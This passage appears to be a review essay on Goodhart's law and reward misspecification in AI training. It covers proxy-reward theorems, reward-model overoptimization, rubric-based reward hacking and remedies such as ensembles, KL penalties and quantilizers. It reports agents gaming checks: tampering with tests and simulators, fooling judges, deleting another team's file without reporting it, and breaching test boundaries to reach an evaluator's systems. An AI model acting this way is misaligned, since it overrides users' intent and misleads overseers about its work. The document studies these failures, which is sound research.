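Estimating the likelihood of catastrophe requires a probability for each proxy that training might produce. These probabilities could come from a simplicity prior, which gives more probability to functions that short programs can compute, and there is some evidence that neural networks favor simple functions. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and according to Cross, the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe as large or as small as one likes. A useful estimate would have to start from how real networks learn.

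Many proxies that don't meet the strict definition of catastrophic would still lower human value with some optimizers. The theorems therefore leave out many harmful proxies, and they give no odds for the ones they cover.

Other researchers describe the error by its probability distribution, so they can at least calculate typical results. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The measure is M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error's distribution, which is how quickly large errors become rare.

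If the goal and the error are independent and normal, Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse gives an expected goal value that rises steadily with the measured value. Choosing a higher score therefore still improves the expected result, though not to the level the score suggests. But if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous values are less rare, and the goal is light-tailed, the very highest scores come mostly from error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and concludes that this combination can then make optimization harmful instead of merely useless.

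The training method also matters, because the theorems about final states assume the optimizer reaches those states. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies errors in the reward used for policy-gradient training, a method that makes a model's better-scoring outputs more likely. The familiar harmful error gives a bad output a higher reward than the best output. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its designers did not want.

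A proxy can also cause harm in a less obvious way, by giving a bad output a middling reward. Suppose the best output gets a reward of 1, the bad one gets 0.6, and the untrained model's outputs average 0.3. The proxy ranks the best output first, so an optimizer that fully maximized it would choose that output. But the bad output scores above the model's average, so training can make it more likely at first and then stall near it. How much this matters depends on how long training continues.

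### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information an objective must contain to be safe. Their objectives are consequentialist, meaning that they score outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. They define catastrophe using two reference points:

- The contemporary value V₀ is the best expected result of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or about what people want. A humanoid robot run by an untrained network, for example, falls over and lies there.
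- The primordial value V̄ is the best expected result when a highly capable agent optimizes an objective that contains no information about what people want. The same robot, now superintelligent, might rearrange the world to match the preferences of a random network.

Marklund and colleagues assume that the primordial value is close to zero and far below the contemporary value. They set a threshold V† between the two and call any result below it catastrophic. By this definition, a catastrophe is considerably worse than the result of doing nothing, though not as bad as what an agent would cause by deliberately pursuing the opposite of what people want.

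In an energy-grid example from Marklund and colleagues, a coding agent's objective is to minimize power outages and write code that passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits and changes the simulator to keep passing the tests. The grid then looks more reliable by both measures while the risk of a huge blackout grows. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

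Their main theorem puts a minimum on the number of bits of information about people's true preferences that a safe objective must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) × d(V†, v)

Here p is the chance that a capable agent can bring about a given outcome, averaged over environments, for whichever outcome is easiest to reach. The number v is the primordial value plus half of its standard deviation, and

d(V†, v) = V† log₂(V†/v) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − v))

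The second factor, d, grows as good outcomes become rarer, because it then takes more information to identify one. The factor 1/p appears because any single good outcome may be unreachable. If each outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being reachable, the objective must rank about a thousand safe outcomes before the agent can expect to find one it can reach.

For the coding agent, an outcome is a whole history of future prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe history might take terabytes and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of them, which is more than any designer could supply.

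With other values, the minimum is a practical amount of training data. If V† = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p is one in a billion, d is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes. For d to reach a terabyte at the same threshold, v would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. This is conceivable if nearly every possible history is worthless noise, and the prohibitive total depends on that assumption.

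It also depends on the assumption that each outcome's value is independent of every other's. Under that assumption, if people approve of one day's operation of the grid, the agent learns nothing about an almost identical day. Real preferences are not independent in this way, and learning from examples works only because similar cases usually deserve similar judgments.

Marklund and colleagues recognize the limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and different groups are still independent. The formula is the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching the most reachable group. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes should be about equally reachable, so a group would be no easier to reach than one of its members.

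That argument holds only if every history in a group is reachable in exactly the same environments. For a broad group, such as all the histories in which the grid keeps running normally, it seems more natural to assume that an agent could reach at least one member in almost any environment. If an agent could reach a member of one such group in half of all environments, 1/p would be 2 instead of a billion, and the theorem's information requirement would be very small. A safe objective might still be hard to write, but the theorem would no longer show that it was.

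### Why limited capability can help

In the same model, a weaker optimizer can do better than a perfect one. Marklund and colleagues start from P₀, a distribution spread evenly over the best uninformed policies, and let the agent choose a new distribution P that maximizes

λ × (expected proxy reward under P) − d_KL(P, P₀)

The last term measures how far P has moved from P₀, and λ is the optimization pressure. They prove that however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ above zero give a result better than the contemporary value. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. It requires only that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite and that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others.

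The solution multiplies the starting probability of each policy by e^(λr), where r is its expected proxy reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Cross and colleagues use the same formula as an example of an optimizer, so their railway can illustrate the effect. The table gives expected human value as the pressure rises, first with all four settings equally likely at the start and then with the crash starting at one in a thousand and the others equally likely:

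| Optimization pressure | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All settings equally likely | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Crash starts at 1 in 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

The agent's values, including its mistake about the crash, are the same in both rows. When the crash starts out rare, moderate pressure mostly moves probability from the poor settings to the good one, and the agent's values are correct for those settings. The mistake causes harm only under strong pressure. When the crash is common from the start, even slight pressure does harm.

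Limited optimization helps here because the starting behavior is already fairly safe. Marklund and colleagues ensure this by starting from the best uninformed policies. Their theorem guarantees some improvement, but the improvement could be tiny, and the theorem doesn't show how to find the right amount of optimization. The agent's own score can't be used as a warning either, since it rises steadily in both rows of the table while human value falls toward zero.

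## What AI systems do with qualities their objective omits

The theorems above show what can happen when a system optimizes an incomplete objective. To find out what happens in practice, researchers have to measure the omitted quality separately and see whether it reaches a limit, moves part of the way or stays where it was.

### Training and optimizing a reward model

Developers cannot ask a person to judge every answer a language model writes during training, so they train a second network to predict people's judgments. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the usual process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

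1. The language model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the answer they prefer.
2. Developers train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score R, to predict those choices.
3. They train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In step 2, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

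This gives 50 percent if the scores are equal, 73 percent if A is ahead by 1, and 88 percent if A is ahead by 2. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Step 3 normally uses reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simpler alternative is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods favor answers that the reward model overrates, as the optimizer's curse predicts. Reinforcement learning also moves the language model toward answers unlike those in the comparison data, just as optimizers moved toward airfoils unlike those in the surrogates' training data.

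### A score that rises while quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when this process goes too far. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people because collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimized a language model against each one, and scored the results with the gold model.

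Here the gold score is the true objective, and the proxy is a smaller model that predicts the whole score with some errors. Since nobody left a particular quality out of the proxy, the experiment is closer to optimizing against a flawed simulator than to Russell's case.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of distance from the starting model used above. With the gold score set to zero at the start, the results fitted these formulas:

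- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data, among other things. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

The methods differ more in practice than in these figures. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly with n. If the gold score peaked at n = 100, it would return to zero only at about n = 5 million, assuming the gold-score formula still held there. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it up to 60,000. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so training for about 2.7 times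 as long as the best run would remove the whole gain.

Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the reward model faster than one with 1.2 billion in this test. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was about the same.

The fall also rules out the simple case described earlier, in which errors are independent and normally distributed and the average gold score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors had a different distribution or another mechanism was at work.

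An imperfect reward model may not produce this curve. Optimization can also lead to steady improvement or immediate decline, depending on whether the model's errors favor the answers that optimization finds. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error shared by every answer does no harm, because it leaves their ranking unchanged, as it did for the airfoils above.

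### Later measurements

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and used each one to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score followed

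a + b√(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak, while a straight line in M explained 57.1 percent. A formula using log M without the square root explained 99.0 percent, and it did slightly better when the labels were noisy. The results therefore support slow growth more firmly than they support the square root.

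More data lets developers optimize further before the gold score peaks, but if the square-root formula is right, each improvement takes far more data than the last. Raising √(log M) by 0.5 takes 16 times as many comparisons starting from 600, and about 45 times as many starting from 300,000. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted the language model's answers and did not train the model itself, so the formula still needs to be tested with reinforcement learning.

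Wolf and colleagues examined what happens when developers repeat the whole process, collecting new comparisons on the latest model's answers each time. This resembles running an accurate flow solver during an airfoil search instead of only at the end. Overoptimization shrank over four rounds, especially when each new reward model also learned from all the earlier comparisons. But a small amount remained under every design they tried, and most methods gained little after the third round. Their language model had only 410 million parameters, so the figures may not apply to current systems.

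The same rise and fall appears in rubric-based training, which uses a newer kind of objective. Each prompt comes with a checklist, a language model acting as judge marks which items an answer satisfies, and the reward is the weighted share of items satisfied. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions. Every 20 steps, they tested it on separate sets of questions and had two judges grade the same answers, the inexpensive one used in training and a stronger model that cost 20 times as much.

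On the medical questions, the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then averaged 28.2 percent over steps 400 to 600. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 percent to about 46 percent.

In the science run, one omitted quantity, length, did reach a limit. The reward formula had no term for it, and late in training every answer ran to the maximum the researchers allowed. These answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied items about structure but added little content. People had set this limit, as they had set the minimum wall thickness in the bracket contest.

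The stronger judge is still a model, and its scores can be wrong. If its errors change as the answers change, its scores could fall while the answers improve, which a constant bias could not cause. Its scores could also rise while the answers get worse, and an experiment that relies on a gold judge would miss that damage. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed graders, describes a case in which training against judges that reason before grading produced answers that fooled the gold judge as well.

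### Answers that cover more and help less

A falling gold score doesn't show which quality got worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured several qualities separately. They also distinguished a judge that misapplies the checklist, which is like a faulty simulator, from a checklist that leaves out a quality.

One study of faulty judging compared a weak and a strong training judge with a panel of three leading models. It measured the share of checklist items with newly earned credit that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent during medical training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

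A better judge did not solve the other problem. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the checklist. Without the checklist, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. Ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 show what changed:

| Quality | Average change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
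| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Conciseness fell by nearly half of the scale's six-point range, and the other qualities fell much less. On average, they declined without reaching a floor.

The checklists help explain the direction. About 90 percent of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 9 percent to errors or content it should avoid. During training, answers satisfied more of the first kind, rising from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, and slightly less of the second, falling from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Answers also grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation. They also ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure variation between training runs.

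*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the cause more directly. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Rephrasing alone changed the reward by about one point, so the effects of the deletion and the added test are no larger than noise.

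These figures work like the shadow prices described earlier. An optimizer would gain about 6 points by replacing the key recommendation with a mention of another item.

Training changed the model in the direction these incentives suggest. Its checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score for appropriateness, based on separate criteria written by physicians, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

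A further experiment suggests that how the reward combined checklist items affected appropriateness more than answer length did. Halving the maximum length made answers 42 percent shorter but barely changed appropriateness, at 27.1. When an answer earned credit for a group of the same items only if it satisfied all of them, appropriateness rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Part of the loss therefore came from adding up separate items, which let easy ones make up for a missing important one. Answers grew longer as a side effect of collecting those items. Mahmoud and colleagues instead attributed the loss to what the checklists omitted. Both explanations may be partly right, since regrouping the items left most of the loss in place.

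The effect also varied by subject:

| Subject | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 |
| Science | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 |
| Writing | +16.0 |

In writing, extra material also raised the reward, yet the separately measured quality improved. Two judges who saw no checklist also preferred the trained model's writing in nearly every comparison. The researchers aren't sure why, but suggest that models may work new material into the piece instead of adding it at the end. The decline in science is less certain. One judge without a checklist preferred the original model in 90 percent of comparisons, but the other did so in only about 1 percent.

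### Agents that cheat on their tasks

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing files or running commands. These tools give it more ways to meet a stated goal without doing what the user wanted. If the goal is to make a program's tests pass, an agent can fix the program or tamper with the tests.

The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents take such shortcuts. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

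In one scenario, the user asked the agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The goal covered free space but not the other team's work. As in the shared-budget problem, the file took up the resource the agent was trying to free.

The rates differ enormously:

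| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All of these models faced the same kinds of incomplete goals, but they cheated at different rates, with a nearly eightfold difference between two of Google's models. An incomplete goal alone therefore does not make frequent cheating inevitable.

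A developer that penalizes cheating during training has put honesty about the task into the objective. The 0.8 percent cheating rate may therefore come from a more complete objective, so it does not show that omitted qualities are safe. At that rate, an agent would still cheat about eight times in 1,000 runs of similar scenarios, although the rate in everyday work could be higher or lower.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating in cybersecurity tests, where an agent must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. The rules define which systems it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested broke these limits at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the machine they were running on or probed the testing software for the answer. AISI used another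 language model to find these attempts, checked that model against known examples, and treats the resulting rates as minimums.

In one test, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible to complete without breaking the rules. The model tried to reach AISI's own systems by running code on an outside service, which triggered a security alert.

Cheating rates did not rise or fall with model capability. AISI concluded that training methods substantially influence cheating. This is plausible, but neither AISI nor Gray Swan trained otherwise identical models for different lengths of time or with different rewards. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the variation in cheating comes from training pressure. The rubric experiments follow each model through training, but they use small question-answering models rather than agents.

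Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that developers can never specify their intentions perfectly and that training never exactly satisfies even the specified objective. They find it plausible that strong optimization causes harm by default, and they say nobody can know in advance at what point the harm begins. They therefore call for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI.

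The gains in writing and the low cheating rates show that optimization at present levels does not always cause harm. They don't refute the argument, which concerns stronger optimization than these tests involved. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold score from the size of the reward model, but only because they had a gold model to measure it with. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign of the turning point that needs no outside judge. They compared the probability the model assigned to an answer with and without the checklist in its input. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's checklist score. But because it tracks the checklist score, it might not reveal a decline in qualities the checklist leaves out.

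### Network parameters and outcomes in the world

Another objection is that classical optimization is a poor guide to deep learning. Most of a network's parameters don't become enormous during training, as one might expect if optimizers push unspecified variables to extremes, although some that rescale signals inside the network can grow into the hundreds. In one idealized theory, the average change in a parameter shrinks toward zero as the network gets wider.

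The natural reply is that Russell's claim concerns outcomes people care about, and parameters are design variables. Small changes in many design variables can add up to a large change in the result. Suppose a network's output is

f = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N)/√N

where the w's are parameters and each input x is 1 or −1. Changing every parameter by c/√N, in the direction of its input, changes the output by c. With a million parameters and c = 10, each parameter moves by only 0.01. Similarly, Drela's optimizer needed only a small bump on an airfoil to change its drag considerably.

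Keeping a model's parameters moderate does not guarantee moderate outcomes. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model's parameters unchanged, yet the gold score still rose and then fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The same can happen when an optimizer changes only the wording of a prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a revised prompt that raised a measure of how well a system explained its decisions from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The system had picked up the expected vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects.

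The reply does not address another part of the objection, that training a model hard on some measure does not make the model pursue that measure by every available means. Developers trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to predict text. If asked to choose its own training material, it does not pick the most predictable text it can find, even though this would improve its score. Training can optimize a score without necessarily producing a model that has the same goal.

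Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model tries, so a model that never produces an answer exploiting a flaw never earns the reward for it. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Models began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 training steps, and took longer when the bias was less related to the task. They never exploited the other two, which an optimizer that searched every possible answer would have found.

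## Which engineering remedies carry over to AI

When a narrow objective produced a bad design, engineers added operating conditions, designed for the worst case, gave the optimizer less freedom, or rewrote the problem and ran it again. AI developers have a version of each of these remedies.

### More environments and more rewards

For an AI system, adding operating conditions means training it in more varied situations. The usual method, domain randomization, draws each training situation at random from a fixed distribution. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can fail, using a simulated mouse that should find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always goes there does almost as well as one that looks for cheese.

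Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1 percent of the training mazes, and reaching it scores 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores 0.99 on average, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce either that mouse or one that seeks the cheese. If the cheese is outside the corner in most mazes after training, the corner-seeking mouse fails in most of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Randomly varying the training situations is reliable only if the situations that distinguish the two behaviors are common enough to noticeably affect the average score. An airfoil designer can space the sampled speeds over a known range, but a large network would need billions of situations under Drela's rule of adding conditions in proportion to the number of design variables.

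Their alternative is to let an adversary choose the mazes. It picks mazes where the mouse has high regret, which is the best achievable score minus the mouse's actual score. The corner-seeking mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a regret of 1 when it is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps moving the cheese until the mouse learns to look for it. In theory, if training gets the worst-case regret within ε of the minimum, the mouse will score within ε of the best possible in any mix of the available mazes.

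Using regret instead of the raw score matters because an adversary that minimized the score could keep choosing mazes where the cheese is unreachable, which would teach the mouse nothing.

In experiments on small grid worlds, adversarial training was more robust than training on random variations, although it did not always find the behavior the theory describes. It also requires a way to train in the situations that reveal the problem, and a reward that is correct in them. It can therefore help when training left out a condition, but not when the reward left out a quality.

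Developers can use several reward signals to try to cover more qualities. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that reward hacking often arises because developers compress complex aims into a single number, and that richer signals such as checklists leave fewer loopholes. But if developers add up the checklist items, a model can make up for a missing recommendation by including extra items that are easy to satisfy, as the medical experiments showed.

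*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* turns the all-or-nothing groups of checklist items described earlier into a full method, with two to five groups per checklist. This resembles replacing a weighted sum with constraints. If the items are independent, a small increase in the chance of satisfying item i raises the expected reward in proportion to

(weight of the group) × (probability that all the other items in the group hold)

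If the model satisfies each of the other three items in a group of four half the time, the probability that it satisfies all three is 1/8. If it satisfies each 90 percent of the time, the probability is about 0.73. The reward therefore favors completing a group over collecting scattered items. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit regardless of the rest of the answer. In the earlier experiment with edited answers, adding a needless high-risk test lowered the score by 5.8 points under this reward, while the ordinary reward did not penalize it.

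After training with these groups, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 36.8 for appropriateness, compared with 26.0 after ordinary checklist training, and its checklist score was also higher. Its appropriateness score was still well below the 54.1 it had before any training. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.8 for appropriateness with the groups and 29.5 with ordinary checklist training. Some of the original problem remains because the reward still adds the groups together, so a model can make up for failing one group by completing another.

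Another method, rubric dropout, randomly removes some checklist items at each training step. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), this ensures that the model never optimizes the same checklist twice. It works like Huyse and Lewis's random shifting of the sampled speeds. Dropping items also cannot add a quality that is missing from the full checklist. Neth makes the same point about sets of proxies, which can all miss a feature that nobody can measure.

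### Ensembles and pessimistic rewards

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed trusses for the worst load in a set. The AI counterpart is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two ways to do this. One uses the lowest score in the ensemble, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. For example, with three reward models:

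| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A scores higher under the plain average, but B scores higher under both cautious rules. Using the lowest score prevents overoptimization as long as at least one reward model does not overrate the answer.

The connection with robust engineering is more than an analogy. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single reward with a probability distribution and draws on the robust optimization that Ben-Tal helped develop. A standard formula from that field is

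effective reward = −τ log E[e^(−r/τ)]

where r is the uncertain reward and τ controls the caution. When τ is very large, this is the average reward, and as τ approaches zero it becomes the lowest possible one. If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance s², the formula gives μ − s²/(2τ), which is the rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance.

All these rules depend on the reward models making different mistakes. If J models have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance only as much as averaging

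J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for nine language models used as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

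*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge overrates long answers by one point. The judges do not disagree, and their scores are the same as if long answers really were one point better. Finding the error requires an outside measure of quality.

They also tested five judges on math problems with known answers. A small model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and they selected the one with the highest combined score from the judges. Five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. Combining the scores by taking the lowest gave 13 correct answers out of 120, almost the same as the 12 from taking the average. This is a weak test of the two rules because the small model could rarely solve the problems, but it gives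 no sign that the more cautious rule, taking the lowest score, works better than averaging.

A different approach makes a single reward model pessimistic. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained an ordinary reward model on people's choices between summaries. They then repeatedly had a language model write 64 summaries of a text, picked the one the reward model scored highest, and adjusted the reward model to lower that score relative to a typical summary's. The adjusted model also had to keep predicting people's choices accurately, which stopped it from rating everything badly.

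They optimized a language model against each reward model, with and without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table gives the share of the optimized model's summaries that a larger language model preferred to human-written ones. The starting model's share was 25.6 percent.

| Reward model | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.2% | 40.2% |
| Pessimistic | 40.8% | 36.0% |

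Without the penalty, optimizing the ordinary reward made the model much worse than it was at the start. The pessimistic method prevented this, but its best result was only 0.6 points above the best ordinary one. Its advantage was larger in a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the true score was available. It reached 98.3 there, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary method with a penalty.

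These models were small, with about a billion parameters for the summaries. The theory behind the method also assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward exactly and that the data cover the good answers. The method therefore protects against errors in estimating what people chose, but if people ignored a quality when choosing, a pessimistic estimate of their choices leaves it out too.

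### Limiting how far the optimizer can go

Drela advised designers to keep the degrees of freedom to a minimum. AI developers seldom do this literally, since they want large networks, but they limit how far training can move the network's behavior. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) gives the usual objective, which is to maximize the average of

r − β log(P/P₀)

where r is the reward for an answer, P is the probability that the model gives that answer, P₀ is the probability that the reference model gives it, and β sets the size of the penalty. The reference model is normally a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Making an answer ten times as likely costs about 2.3β. The average penalty is β times the KL divergence, so this is the same trade-off as in Marklund and colleagues' model, with an optimization pressure of 1/β.

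The summary experiment above shows how much this can help with an ordinary reward model.

However, distance from the reference model is a crude measure of danger. Good answers can be far from it. The pessimistic model scored 40.8 percent with a KL divergence of 114, while the ordinary model scored 40.2 percent with a KL divergence of only 9.2. A model can also give harmful answers while staying close to the reference. If the reference model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 1,000 tries, always giving that answer produces a KL divergence of only log 1,000, or about 6.9, on that prompt. In the medical experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a stronger penalty restored appropriateness only once it had stopped the model from learning.

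*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests a better limit, which is to steer training toward flat regions, where small changes in the network's parameters have little effect on the objective. It gives theoretical and experimental evidence that reward models are more accurate there. In several language-model experiments, this method worked better than a KL penalty, and in one it stopped a model from fooling the judge that graded its math. An airfoil with low drag over a range of speeds is also at a flat optimum, while Drela's single-point airfoil was at a sharp one. In the airfoil comparison, though, flatness means that drag changes little with flight conditions, not with the design variables.

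Early stopping limits distance by ending the training run. In the rubric experiment described earlier, stopping the medical run near step 240 would have avoided the later three-point drop in the stronger judge's score. But early stopping requires a trustworthy measure of quality during training, and it does not help with qualities that decline from the first step.

A quantilizer limits optimization by adding randomness. It ranks the actions that some ordinary, trusted behavior might produce by score, then picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the highest-scoring action. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe even if nobody can tell which apple is bad.

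The railway example shows how the choice of q matters. Suppose again that ordinary behavior causes the crash once in 1,000 times, that the other three settings are equally likely, and that the agent wrongly rates the crash highest:

| Fraction kept, q | Chance of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| one third | 0.3% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.89 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.81 |
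| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

A quantilizer can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If ordinary behavior has an expected harm of c, the quantilizer's is therefore at most c/q, and a designer who can accept an expected harm of r should choose q no smaller than c/r. *Embedded Agency* points out that nobody has a good way to estimate c or choose r. The bound also applies only to a single choice. If each choice at q = 10 percent had a 1 percent chance of causing a crash, an agent that made 100 independent choices would have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one.

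Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers because their theorems concern unlimited optimization, but they don't test one. Best-of-n sampling gives indirect evidence because, like a quantilizer, it limits how much more likely an answer can become, in this case to at most n times its original probability. When Xu and colleagues used the ordinary reward model to choose the best of 128 summaries, 34.2 percent of the chosen summaries were preferred, compared with 7.2 percent after reinforcement learning with the same reward model and no penalty.

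### Changing the objective along the way

Drela looked at each bad airfoil, added a constraint and ran the program again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied two formal versions of this process in their robot model.

One remedy is to keep every omitted attribute at its starting level. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, provided the proxy values the included attributes as people do. In the recommender example, suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 0, and diversity and well-being start at 5. The unrestricted system ended with a utility of 14.1. If the system has to leave diversity and well-being at 5, it raises the other two to 5 and reaches the maximum utility of 20.

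But the restriction can rule out every improvement. If revenue and quality start at 1 while diversity and well-being start at 7, there is no spare capacity, so the system can do nothing and utility stays at 16. Raising utility would require giving up some diversity or well-being.

The other version lets a person replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this does not help by itself. In the worst case, the robot immediately destroys a large amount of some omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe choice is to switch it off before it starts. They therefore assume the efficient robot described earlier, which makes no needless changes. If the proxy always contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity (the most utility gained per unit of resource), small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility.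 The person has to update the proxy often enough that the robot can make only small changes in between.

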